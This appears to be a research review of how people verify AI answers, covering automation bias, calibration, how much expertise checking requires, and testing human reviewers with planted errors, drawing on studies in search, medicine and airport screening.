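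In the second experiment, 17.6% of the people who had correctly rated an article false or misleading changed their rating to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated it true changed to false. However, nobody in that experiment judged an article twice without searching, so some of the change may come from being asked again. The first and last experiments don't have this problem.

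These experiments measured belief, which is not quite the same as confidence. Their closest measure to confidence was a seven-point scale from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". Ratings of false articles rose by about a quarter of a point in the three before-and-after experiments and showed no reliable increase in the other two.

### What the searches returned

In the fifth experiment, a browser plug-in recorded the first ten Google results, and the researchers looked up each site's reliability score from NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets. Among people searching about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable site, compared with 15% of those searching about a true one. Searchers believed false articles more often than non-searchers when at least a tenth of their results were unreliable, and about as often when they saw only very reliable sites.

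Aslett and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't show causation, because people's own searches determined what they saw. About 9% of queries were just the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". Searches that included "engineered" before "famine" returned an unreliable site 63% of the time, while searches for "famine" without "engineered" never did.

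The study has weaknesses. The fact-checkers often disagreed with one another, and the effect was weaker for the articles they most agreed were false. In the fifth experiment, 62% of the search group dropped out, compared with 20% of the other group. The researchers found no meaningful differences between the people who remained in the two groups, but they could compare only the characteristics they had recorded.

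Elsweiler and colleagues reanalysed the searches from the fifth experiment and argue that how people search matters more than whether they do. People who recognised a false article had made more queries than those who didn't (1.82 on average, against 1.53) and had seen results from more reliable sites. Their own experiment on search tips doesn't test whether searching raised belief, because everyone in it could search.

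In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, by contrast, 104 people rated misleading videos as less credible after searching online, with the average rating falling from 2.2 to 1.9. The ratings were low to begin with, so the search may have strengthened doubts that people already had. But searches don't always reinforce first impressions, since people in Aslett's second experiment abandoned correct verdicts much more often than wrong ones. The results a search returns on a given topic probably matter more than first impressions.

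### Links under a chatbot's answer

Chatbots often list sources under an answer so that people can check it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of these links in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight two-choice questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with answers from a fictional AI that was right half the time. The researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. Some of the AI's answers came with an explanation, some with three links to real, relevant pages, some with both and some with neither. People rated their confidence in their own final answer from 1 to 7.

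| What came with the AI's answer | People right when the AI was right | Confidence | People right when the AI was wrong | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 4.55 | 22% | 4.92 |
| Links | 73% | 5.50 | 32% | 5.43 |
| Explanation | 78% | 5.26 | 17% | 5.47 |
| Explanation and links | 80% | 5.83 | 23% | 5.61 |

Links improved reliance. Without an explanation, they reduced the share of people who followed a wrong answer from 78% to 68%, and raised the share who followed a right one from 67% to 73%. But confidence rose in both cases. It rose about twice as much when the AI was right (0.95 points) as when it was wrong (0.51), although accuracy improved less when the AI was right. Overall, people given links alone were right 53% of the time, little better than chance, yet rated their confidence at about 5.5 out of 7. When the AI was wrong, an explanation without links lowered accuracy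 and raised confidence.

With a bare answer, people were more confident when the AI was wrong than when it was right. With links, they were about equally confident either way, which is a small improvement in discrimination. These figures can't show exactly how overconfident people were, because a seven-point rating isn't a probability.

### What a click can and can't show

People opened at least one link between 22% and 28% of the time, depending on the kind of answer, and 189 of the 308 never opened any. They clicked about as often when the AI was right as when it was wrong. The links must have raised confidence even among people who didn't open them, unless the clickers started out much less confident than everyone else. When the AI was right and gave no explanation, links raised average confidence by 0.95 points and 28% of people clicked. If only the clickers had gained confidence, they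 would have needed to gain about 3.4 points on average, but someone starting from the average of 4.55 can gain at most 2.45.

Some participants wrote that an answer with sources seemed more credible, and 29 said they had gone against the AI because it gave no sources. A log of clicks would miss this effect. The presence of links is also not a valid instrument for the effect of clicking, because links change the decisions of people who never click.

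Opening a link doesn't guarantee that the check succeeds, either. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, although the linked pages tended to be accurate, compared with 24% for people who had links and ignored them. The difference may not be due to clicking, because the people who clicked may have been more careful.

Before this experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then revisit the same questions with suggested follow-up prompts, such as asking for sources or challenging the answer. Confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in eight, but people changed their answer in only three, always from wrong to right. Those whose confidence rose mentioned sources, additional information and ChatGPT repeating itself. The numbers are small, but the pattern resembles the one in the table at the start of this section.

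### Evidence and reliability labels beside an AI's verdict

People open evidence far more often when it is on the same screen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, with the two documents behind each verdict available at a click. Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Participants still chose to use the AI's verdict 36% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 73% when it was right.

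Among people who saw no explanation of the verdict, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw different kinds of explanation. But the group without explanations relied on wrong verdicts about as often as the others (36%, against 32% and 39%), and the type of explanation made no difference to confidence. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show whether access to evidence raises confidence. The researchers had removed the source names, and some participants judged the documents by whether they contained statistics. An impressive figure in a misleading document could therefore make someone surer of a wrong verdict.

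The experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* tested labels that indicate how reliable an answer is. Each of 5,151 people saw one screenshot of a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The wrong answers included advice to water a snake plant every day and a starting dose five times the correct one. Some screenshots showed source icons or a sign of high or low confidence.

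On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63. They rated answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62, so the label influenced people about as much as whether the answer was right. Both effects were small, and the labels no longer affected trust once people learned whether the answer was correct. Participants only looked at a picture and couldn't check anything, so the result concerns first impressions.

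### Why confidence might rise

Three explanations are plausible, but these experiments didn't isolate any of them. One is that people count sources that copied each other as separate confirmations. Aslett and colleagues point out that low-quality news sites often reuse one another's stories. A researcher could test this explanation by giving some people five pages based on the same original and others five pages based on separate evidence, all supporting the same answer. If both groups become equally confident, people are ignoring whether the sources are independent.

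Another possibility is fluency, the tendency to believe text that reads easily. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is one reason explanations persuade people, but they didn't vary how well the explanations read. They did find that people noticed some flaws. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, including one that gave Brazil 213 million of South America's 430 million people but concluded that this was more than two-thirds. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may explain part of the gap. Giving people the same content in polished and clumsy prose would test fluency directly.

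People may also become more confident because they made an effort to check. A Nieman Lab article about Aslett's study describes the appeal of ideas that people feel they worked to discover. Nieman Lab covers journalism. A researcher could test this by having one person search while another reads the same pages for the same time without having chosen them. If the searcher ends up more confident, the searching itself has contributed. Effort can't be the whole explanation, because the links in Kim's experiment apparently raised confidence even in people who didn't open them.

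Links may raise people's confidence because they assume the AI has already done the checking. One interviewee in *When Should I Trust This?* took a high-confidence label to mean that the chatbot had verified its answer, and another felt that a link made it seem to have done research. Kim and colleagues varied the links at random, so there is good evidence that displaying them raises confidence, but the explanation is based on what people said.

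### When the extra confidence is justified

Higher confidence can be justified even when accuracy stays the same. If people are right 80% of the time but only 60% sure, a check that raises their confidence to 80% improves their calibration without changing any answers. A doctor who looks up a half-remembered dose and finds it was right has good reason to feel surer.

If people are already well calibrated, a useful check should raise their confidence in some answers and lower it in others. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right, and a check supports 54 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones.

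| Result of the check | Answers | Right | Justified confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the answer | 62 | 54 | 87% |
| Doesn't support it | 38 | 6 | 16% |
| All | 100 | 60 | 60% |

Average confidence in the original answers should stay at 60%, because the gains on the first group cancel out the losses on the second. If the questions have only two possible answers and people switch whenever the check fails to support their original answer, 86 of their final answers will be right, which would justify an average confidence of 86%. A rise in average confidence is therefore reasonable if accuracy rises to match it or if people were underconfident at the start.

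The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between a person's confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower scores are better. Someone who is 60% sure of every answer and right 60% of the time scores 0.24. If a check raises their confidence to 80% without changing their accuracy, the score worsens to 0.28. If it instead leads them to the confidence levels in the table, the score improves to 0.12.

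### What to record

A study of checking should ask people for the percentage chance that the AI's answer is right, after they see it and again after they check it. This is easier to interpret than confidence in the person's own final answer, which Kim and colleagues asked about. When a check exposes the AI's mistake and the person corrects it, confidence in the AI's answer should fall, but confidence in the final answer should rise.

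Researchers should report the change in confidence separately for right and wrong AI answers. If confidence goes from 60% to 80% on right answers and from 60% to 30% on wrong ones, the check has helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. If it goes to 80% on both, the check has only reassured them. An average across all answers can hide this difference, particularly if the AI is usually right.

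A comparison group should rate the same answers twice without checking in between, since people may become surer just by thinking again. If the AI's answers come with links, another group should see the sources but be unable to open them, which would separate the effect of seeing sources from that of reading them.

Calibration is hard to measure for one person. If a perfectly calibrated person gives 20 answers at 80% confidence, chance alone could easily put their accuracy anywhere from about 60% to nearly 100%. Researchers should therefore estimate calibration for groups, and employers shouldn't use it to rate individual staff after a handful of cases.

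## How much the checker must know

A person can open a page that exposes an error and still miss the error. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, for example, someone checking the chatbot's wrong date for the first country to recognise internet access as a human right might open an accurate account of Estonia's law and take it as confirmation, because they don't know enough law to see that it doesn't support the answer.

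### Diligence multiplied by recognition

A checker's chance of catching an error is the chance of opening the decisive evidence, times the chance of then recognising the contradiction, times the chance of then acting on it. In an invented example, a diligent novice opens the evidence 90% of the time, recognises the contradiction 30% of the time and then acts on it 90% of the time. The novice catches 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 24%, of the errors. An expert who opens the evidence only 50% of the time, but recognises 90% of contradictions and acts on them as often as the novice, catches 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 41%.

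| | Opens the evidence 50% of the time | Opens it 90% of the time | Gain from diligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 14% caught | 24% caught | 11 points |
| Expert | 41% caught | 73% caught | 32 points |

Diligence helps both the novice and the expert, but it helps the expert three times as much. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of diligence depends on the level of expertise. A study that averaged the two gains would report that diligence adds about 22 points, which is too high for novices and too low for experts. A study that included only diligent novices and less diligent experts would find that people who check more catch fewer errors.

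A researcher can look for this interaction by testing people's knowledge before the task and letting the estimated effect of checking vary with that knowledge. The result depends on whether the effect is measured in proportional changes or percentage points. In the table, extra diligence multiplies both people's success by 1.8, so an analysis of proportional changes would show no interaction. Percentage points are usually the better choice because they show how many more errors people catch.

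The calculation leaves out errors that an expert rejects from memory. Including them would widen the expert's lead but shrink the gain from opening the evidence, because the expert would have caught some errors without it.

### Knowledge of the subject, of AI and of checking

Three kinds of knowledge matter when checking AI output, and a person can have one without the others. Knowing the subject helps them recognise a contradiction. Knowing how AI fails, for example that chatbots invent references, helps them decide what to check. Knowing how to check means knowing which record or tool could settle the question. A botanist who has never used a chatbot may spot a wrong species count but accept an invented citation.

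Yazan's team measured something close to the second kind. Their "chatbot literacy" score was based on how familiar people said they were with seven AI-related items. Higher scorers were more likely to answer correctly when the chatbot was wrong. The analysis controlled for how many pages people opened and how many messages they sent, so more checking doesn't explain the benefit. Higher scorers may have read the chatbot's answer more sceptically or made better use of the pages they opened. However, the score measures how well people think they know AI, not whether they can predict its mistakes.

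Feeling familiar with the topic had the opposite effect. When the chatbot was wrong, people whose familiarity rating was one standard deviation higher had about 36% lower odds of answering correctly (coefficient −0.45, p = .005). They gave this rating after answering, so the chatbot's fluent wrong answer may have made the topic feel familiar. A little knowledge may also have made the wrong answer easier to believe. Either way, researchers who want to measure people's knowledge should test it instead of asking them to rate it.

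Less research has examined knowledge of how to check. *The verification divide*, an online learning module about AI at work, describes a 13-item questionnaire on how people verify AI output, how motivated they are to do so and how much they reflect on it. Across six studies with 1,341 people, those with higher scores checked in more varied ways and were more accurate in a live fact-checking task.

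In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten expert biologists who needed all three kinds of knowledge. The biologists study how cells are arranged in tissue, and they used Claude Science, an AI agent that writes and runs analysis code, on their own data. One common step is to have software draw a boundary around every cell in an image. To check the boundaries, a biologist lays them over the original image and judges whether they follow real cells, which takes knowledge of the tissue and of the molecular markers that label it.

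The biologists often knew what they needed to see but couldn't easily get it. The agent produced 75 plots over the ten sessions, none of them interactive, and four people left it to inspect their data in napari, an image viewer they already knew. One of them didn't get a working view until 24 minutes after the first attempt failed. Someone without that experience might have accepted the static plots. The study by Hugie and colleagues had no planted errors or answer key, so it shows how experts check an analysis but not how often they succeed.

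### Clinicians who received wrong advice

Studies of medical images come close to isolating recognition, because the person reading the image already has the decisive evidence in view. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious breast X-rays looked, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging blood vessels in brain scans, with and without an AI that sometimes raised false alarms.

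| Readers | X-rays rated correctly, AI right | X-rays rated correctly, AI wrong | False-alarm scans rated normal, no AI | Same scans rated normal, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience helped in both studies. With the brain scans, it seemed to protect readers completely, though each figure comes from only 30 readings, which implies three readers per group. With the breast X-rays, when the AI was wrong, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones but still gave the wrong rating more than half the time.

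These figures probably overstate how often radiologists make mistakes in practice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the mammography system was simulated and that the researchers set its error rate. The ten correct suggestions at the start also gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system.

The inexperienced radiologists may have missed the AI's errors, or noticed them and deferred anyway. They gave the AI's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*. Someone with those beliefs would reasonably side with the AI in a disagreement. Experience may therefore help partly by making readers more willing to act on what they see.

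Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions*, found that many doctors saw the right answer and then gave it up. In their main experiment, 47 medical students and newly qualified doctors decided whether patients had COPD, a chronic lung disease. With AI support, they saw a lung scan, a table of measurements and a recommendation. The first two always pointed to the correct diagnosis. Participants were right 77% of the time with only the scan, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice.

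The participants thought aloud as they worked, so the researchers could tell what each had concluded before weighing the AI's recommendation. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice, 36 had first reached the right diagnosis, but only 24 of the 44 finished with it, so at least 12 people abandoned a correct diagnosis. One of them listed several signs of COPD, saw that the AI disagreed, and settled on emphysema, a kind of lung damage that can be a symptom of COPD, which let him acknowledge the damage without contradicting the AI.

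Those who rejected the wrong advice didn't rate their own expertise higher than those who followed it, and had no more clinical experience. All of them were beginners, so their expertise differed little. But Jussupow and colleagues also tested 12 radiologists with nine years' experience on average, who did not do reliably better than the beginners when the advice was wrong (p = .53). The radiologists looked harder at the evidence when the AI disagreed with them, yet they chose compromise diagnoses like emphysema more often. Expertise may make it easier to find an explanation that fits both the evidence and the AI's advice. With only 12 radiologists, though, the study could have missed a sizeable benefit of experience.

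Other work also shows experts following wrong advice. Jussupow and colleagues cite a study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases. Hugie and colleagues describe one in which 28 pathology experts, estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue images, gave inaccurate AI estimates more weight when these matched their own initial errors. By contrast, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI output more often than others do. On balance, subject knowledge seems to make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but the reduction ranges from almost none to nearly complete.

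Training in how AI fails may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictional patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations and ordinary medical resources as they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations.

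Physicians with the altered recommendations scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 85%, an adjusted difference of 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the errors lowered scores on the altered cases by about 28 points each. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

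The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled when they have other resources available. Every participant had taken the training, so the trial can't show whether it helped, and untrained physicians might have done worse. It also had no group working without ChatGPT, so the gap measures the harm of wrong advice compared with right advice, not with no advice.

### People who overrate their own competence

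People who think they know a subject well have less reason to check an answer about it or accept a correction. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) grouped people by whether they underestimated, accurately estimated or overestimated their own score on six logic questions. The table compares the groups' relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR).

| | Underrated themselves | Judged themselves accurately | Overrated themselves |
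|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers right | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| RAIR | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| RSR | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

The people who overrated themselves took correct advice only 27% of the time when their own answer was wrong, which is the underreliance the researchers had predicted. But they also gave up correct answers 73% of the time when the advice was wrong. Overconfidence alone can't explain that, because it would have led them to keep their correct answers too. They seem to have been poor at telling which answer was better.

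Extra time didn't make up for this. The least accurate quarter of participants spent about 34 minutes on the whole study and the most accurate quarter about 30, a difference that didn't meet the researchers' threshold for significance. These times include questionnaires and first answers as well as any time spent considering the advice.

The researchers exaggerated the differences between the groups by using the same six questions to decide who had overrated themselves and to measure reliance. Suppose everyone guessed they had got four questions right. Those who got two right would count as overrating themselves and those who got five right as underrating themselves, so the first group would look worse even if nobody had any insight into their own ability. A fairer analysis would form the groups on the first six questions and compare reliance on the next six, among the half of participants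 who had no tutorial in between.

A pilot survey by Huemmer, Shyiramunda and colleagues (2025), in *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving*, suggests that people also overrate AI solutions they can't check. Participants' confidence in the solutions exceeded their ability to verify them by up to 17 percentage points, and the gap grew as the problems got more complex. This is weak evidence, because the survey had 23 participants and the researchers ran no statistical tests.

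### A model of who gains from AI

If the ability to recognise errors differs between people, the same AI tool could help some and harm others. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a paper accepted at the machine-learning conference ICML, work out when this would happen if everyone behaved rationally. In their model, a worker decides whether to do a task by hand or give it to an AI, and how much effort to put into checking the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. The chance that a delegated task ends up right is:

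Chance of success = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × *w*

Here *a* is the chance that the AI is right, *w* is the chance that the worker is right when doing the task by hand, and *c* is the share of the AI's errors that the worker catches. Both effort and checking ability raise *c*. The worker weighs the benefit of success against the effort, while the employer usually cares more about success.

In their main illustration, the AI is right 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The table applies their settings to five workers who are equally quick at the task but differ in checking ability. Effort runs from 0 to 1.

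| Checking ability | Effort the worker chooses | AI errors caught | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 40% | 76% |
| 1 | 0.68 | 58% | 80% |
| 2 | 0.59 | 70% | 83% |
| 4 | 0.47 | 79% | 86% |

The weakest checker delegates everything to the AI and checks nothing, because checking would find too few errors to be worth the trouble. This worker would be right 75% of the time without the AI and is right 65% of the time with it. The worker still prefers the AI, without being lazy or gullible, because it saves so much work and the employer bears most of the cost of the extra mistakes.

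Effort is a poor guide to success even among the workers who do check. The best checker catches more errors than any of the next three and puts in less effort, so an employer who ranked these five people by time spent checking would put the best one fourth.

Huang and colleagues emphasise sharp thresholds, where a tiny difference in ability leads to very different behaviour. With their settings, a worker who is quicker at the task does it by hand until checking ability reaches about 0.35, then delegates everything and checks with an effort of 0.75. At that point the chance of success falls from 75% to 74%, so slightly better checking ability makes the work slightly worse. The jump comes partly from assuming that delegating costs the same per task however much a worker delegates, which makes it best to delegate everything or nothing. When Huang and colleagues let that cost rise with the amount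 delegated, some workers delegate only part of their work and the transition becomes smoother. The thresholds are therefore less certain than the general result that weak checkers can lose from using AI.

The paper also applies the model to data from a clinician who read chest X-rays with and without AI. It estimates that this person's checking effort was 0.90 out of 1 but that they caught only 9% of the AI's errors. This result depends on very little data. The clinician was right on about 15 of 38 cases with the AI, and the AI alone was right on about 14. One more right answer would have doubled the estimated share of errors caught. Huang and colleagues present this analysis as a way to connect data to the model, not as a test of the model.

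A trial with small-business owners in Kenya appears to support the model. *The verification divide* summarises an MIT Sloan Management Review account of the trial, in which hundreds of owners had access to a GPT-4 business adviser through WhatsApp. Revenue and profit rose by about 15% among owners who had been doing well and fell by nearly 10% among those who had been struggling. The researchers thought the struggling owners had followed generic or misleading advice because they lacked the judgement to reject it.

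The pattern fits the model, but other explanations would fit it too. The summary groups owners by how well their businesses were doing, not by how well they caught errors. Struggling owners may have asked harder questions, or had too little money to carry out good advice. Comparing two groups also can't reveal a threshold, since a gradual relationship between ability and benefit would still leave one group better off. A direct test would first measure how many planted errors each owner could find, then give them the adviser and see whether that score predicted who gained.

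AI sometimes helps weaker workers most. *The verification divide* also describes an experiment in Alibaba's customer service, where the weakest staff gained most and the best staff's work got slightly worse. In trials with 4,867 software developers, people with AI completed about 26% more tasks, and less experienced developers gained more. The module's explanation is that these jobs have well-defined tasks and quick feedback, so people can spot mistakes without much expertise.

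### When an outside test can replace expertise

That explanation suggests giving people who can't recognise errors themselves a test whose result is plain to anyone. If such a test raised the diligent novice's chance of recognising a contradiction from 30% to 90%, the novice would catch 73% of errors, far more than the less diligent expert. Without the test, even a novice who opened the evidence every time would catch only 27%.

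People could run a test like this using the applicant profiles in Kupfer's experiment and the drug reference in Lyell's, and the students who took part didn't need to be experts to understand the result. But such a test usually confirms or refutes only part of a claim.

| What the AI produced | Cheap outside test | What still takes knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| A program that sorts names | Run it on lists with known answers | Thinking of unusual names that might break it |
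| A reference to a court case | Look it up in the court's records | Judging whether the case supports the argument |
| A claim that a medicine has been recalled | Look at the regulator's list | Deciding what a patient should take instead |
| A count of cells in a tissue image | Run the code again | Judging whether the boundaries follow real cells |

Hugie and colleagues distinguish between checking that their biologists' analysis code runs and checking that it suits the specimen. Running the code is enough for the first check, but the second may require comparing the output with the tissue image and knowing what the tissue should look like. A novice who runs the code, sees no error message and accepts the cell count has made a confirmatory check, since the code would probably also have run without an error if the boundaries had been wrong.

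Checkers need expertise when no available record or test gives a clear answer and the evidence needs interpretation, as with an X-ray or a legal argument. In such work, longer checks can't make up for missing expertise. The review of medical education reports that people defer to an AI more as its output gets harder to corroborate, so those who most need help are also likely to check least.

Experts can also benefit from an outside test. Several of the doctors who gave up a correct diagnosis had seen the evidence but reconciled it with the AI's advice. A breathing test, the usual way to diagnose COPD, would have been harder to explain away than their own reading of a scan.

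*The verification divide* suggests writing down three concrete checks before giving a task to an AI, such as a figure that must match a named source. Someone who can't think of three should do the task by hand first or give the AI a smaller part of it. The rule is sensible because people find out whether they know how to check the output before they see a persuasive answer. But a novice may write three checks that any plausible answer would pass, so it would help if someone who knows the subject reviewed the list.

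## Testing reviewers with planted errors

A workplace log shows which sources reviewers opened but not which errors they caught. A manager can find out by planting known errors in the AI's output and seeing who catches them. Airports have long tested baggage screeners this way.

### Setting up the test

Planted errors should resemble the AI's real mistakes. If a company's staff approve AI summaries of contracts, a planted error might be a notice period of 60 days where the contract specifies 90. A garbled sentence would be too easy to spot. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes failed visibly and sometimes contained a silent defect. People often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran generic checks or misread the evidence.

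An AI can write the planted errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had people check answers that a language model had extracted from articles about threatened animals. They asked the same model for "plausible but incorrect answers" and edited these to match the right answers in format and detail. According to one article, feeding predators had cut the share of nests they raided from 53% to 22%. The planted answer was that feeding the predators had raised the birds' breeding success by 35%.

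A subject expert should confirm that reviewers could find each planted error using the sources they have. The manager then sets the share of summaries that will contain an error, chooses them at random, and sends them through the normal queue. The expert should also check a random sample of unaltered summaries. Otherwise, the manager might record a false alarm when a reviewer has found a real mistake.

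The manager records whether the reviewer caught each planted error and what they did next, such as correcting it, asking a colleague or approving the summary anyway. The manager also records which verified summaries the reviewer wrongly rejected. The catch rate covers every planted error, whereas relative self-reliance (RSR) counts only cases where the person was right before seeing the advice.

The system must stop a planted error from leaving the queue, whatever the reviewer decides. A reviewer then has to check the original summary, which may contain a mistake of its own. The company should also tell the first reviewer about the planted error, in case they have copied the false figure elsewhere. If even a short delay could hurt someone, as with an urgent medical result, testing reviewers on old cases is safer.

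### Why the test needs right outputs too

Irons and colleagues made 30% of the answers wrong and gave each of 162 participants one of three aids: the full article, three relevant passages, or a second AI's explanation of whether the answer was right. The last two columns are calculated from the published acceptance and accuracy rates.

| Aid | Seconds per correct judgement | Answers accepted | Judgements that were right | Wrong answers caught | Right answers rejected |
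|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 46 | 71.5% | 85.7% | 74% | 9% |
| Three passages | 33 | 64.7% | 83.1% | 81% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25 | 86.5% | 80.8% | 41% | 2% |

People who saw the AI explanation caught far fewer errors but rejected hardly any right answers, so overall accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. A test containing only errors would not show how rarely they rejected right answers.

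Irons and colleagues treated an acceptance rate of 70% as appropriate, because 70% of the answers were right. People with the full article came close to that rate but still accepted about a quarter of the wrong answers. An acceptance rate that matches the AI's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of appropriate reliance.

### How many errors the test needs

A reviewer who catches 9 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 45%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 66%. A manager can't tell from this whether the reviewer catches most errors.

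Suppose the manager wants to know whether opening the contract, as recorded in the log, is associated with catching errors, and that reviewers actually catch 65% of errors when they open it and 45% when they don't. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the manager needs about 96 planted errors reviewed with the contract opened and 96 without. With 20 of each, the test would miss the difference about three times in four. Comparing one reviewer who catches 45% with a fixed standard of 65% takes about 46 errors.

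The next table shows how long this would take if each reviewer handles 100 summaries a day and opens the contract half the time, and the AI makes a mistake in 2% of summaries.

| Summaries with a planted error | Days for one reviewer to see 46 | Days for ten reviewers to see 192 | Total errors compared with usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 23 | 10 | About 2 times |
| 5% | 10 | 4 | About 3.5 times |
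| 20% | 3 | 1 | About 11 times |

A team can therefore find out fairly quickly whether its log is informative, even with few planted errors, but judging an individual takes longer. These figures assume that catches and misses are independent, so the manager will need more planted errors if reviewers differ a lot in skill or many of them see the same error.

If the two catch rates are similar, the log entry is poor evidence of sound reliance. If reviewers who open the contract catch more errors, the entry is a useful predictor, but they may have opened it because they already doubted the AI's output, so making everyone open it may not help.

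### Experts judging an AI's ratings

In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI's ratings of teaching videos. Twelve experts, all with teaching experience, rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, the experts saw the AI's score and reasons, marked on a five-point scale how far they agreed, and could change their own rating. The researchers warned them that the AI could be wrong but didn't mention having changed some of its scores by at least two points.

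The researchers altered 34 of the 120 scores. They excluded eight from the analysis because the experts had no clear consensus or because finding the error required knowledge from outside the video. An expert counted as catching an error if they gave the AI's score one of the two lowest agreement ratings.

Experts caught 44% of the planted errors by giving them low marks, and gave the same low marks to 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 29% of the errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. They also caught more of the scores that were too high (51%) than of those that were too low (40%). These differences are rough because there were only 26 errors.

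The 10% false-alarm rate would matter a lot if most outputs were right. If 20 of 1,000 outputs were wrong, reviewers with these rates would catch about nine of the errors and flag about 98 correct outputs, so more than nine in ten of their flags would be mistaken.

Experts rarely changed their own ratings, revising 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a problem without acting on it. But the experts had already given their own ratings, so keeping them was often the right response to a bad score. Only about 11 of the 312 judgements on planted errors moved towards the false score, or 17% of the revisions. Missed errors therefore did little harm in this experiment, but they would do more in a workplace where the AI's output goes out unless a reviewer stops it.

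### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports use threat image projection, a system that inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into the X-rays of passengers' bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was an inserted image. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the image. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that many countries require the system. At many airports, screeners who catch too few inserted threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

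These scores reflect how well people find real threats. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million false threats that 728 screeners saw at a European airport over four years. They compared the scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners whose catch rate for false threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of finding the real item.

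The airport's system put false threats into 2.9% of bags. About 100 false threats per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, as long as the average catch rate was below 90%. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 if the score can lead to compulsory retraining. Reaching 0.8 took between 159 and 324 false threats per screener, depending on the half-year, so an employer who disciplines someone based on 20 planted errors has very little evidence.

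It is less clear whether false threats help screeners find real ones. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and planting some makes them seem more common. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students search for a T among similar letters. Adding trials that always contained a T, with feedback after each, helped students find more of the rare Ts in the ordinary trials without increasing false alarms.

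However, the benefit was narrow. When students had to look for both T and O but the added trials contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a later experiment showed that participants looked first at letters resembling whichever target the researchers had planted more often. If a company plants only wrong dates, its reviewers may learn to look for those and get no better at noticing missing clauses.

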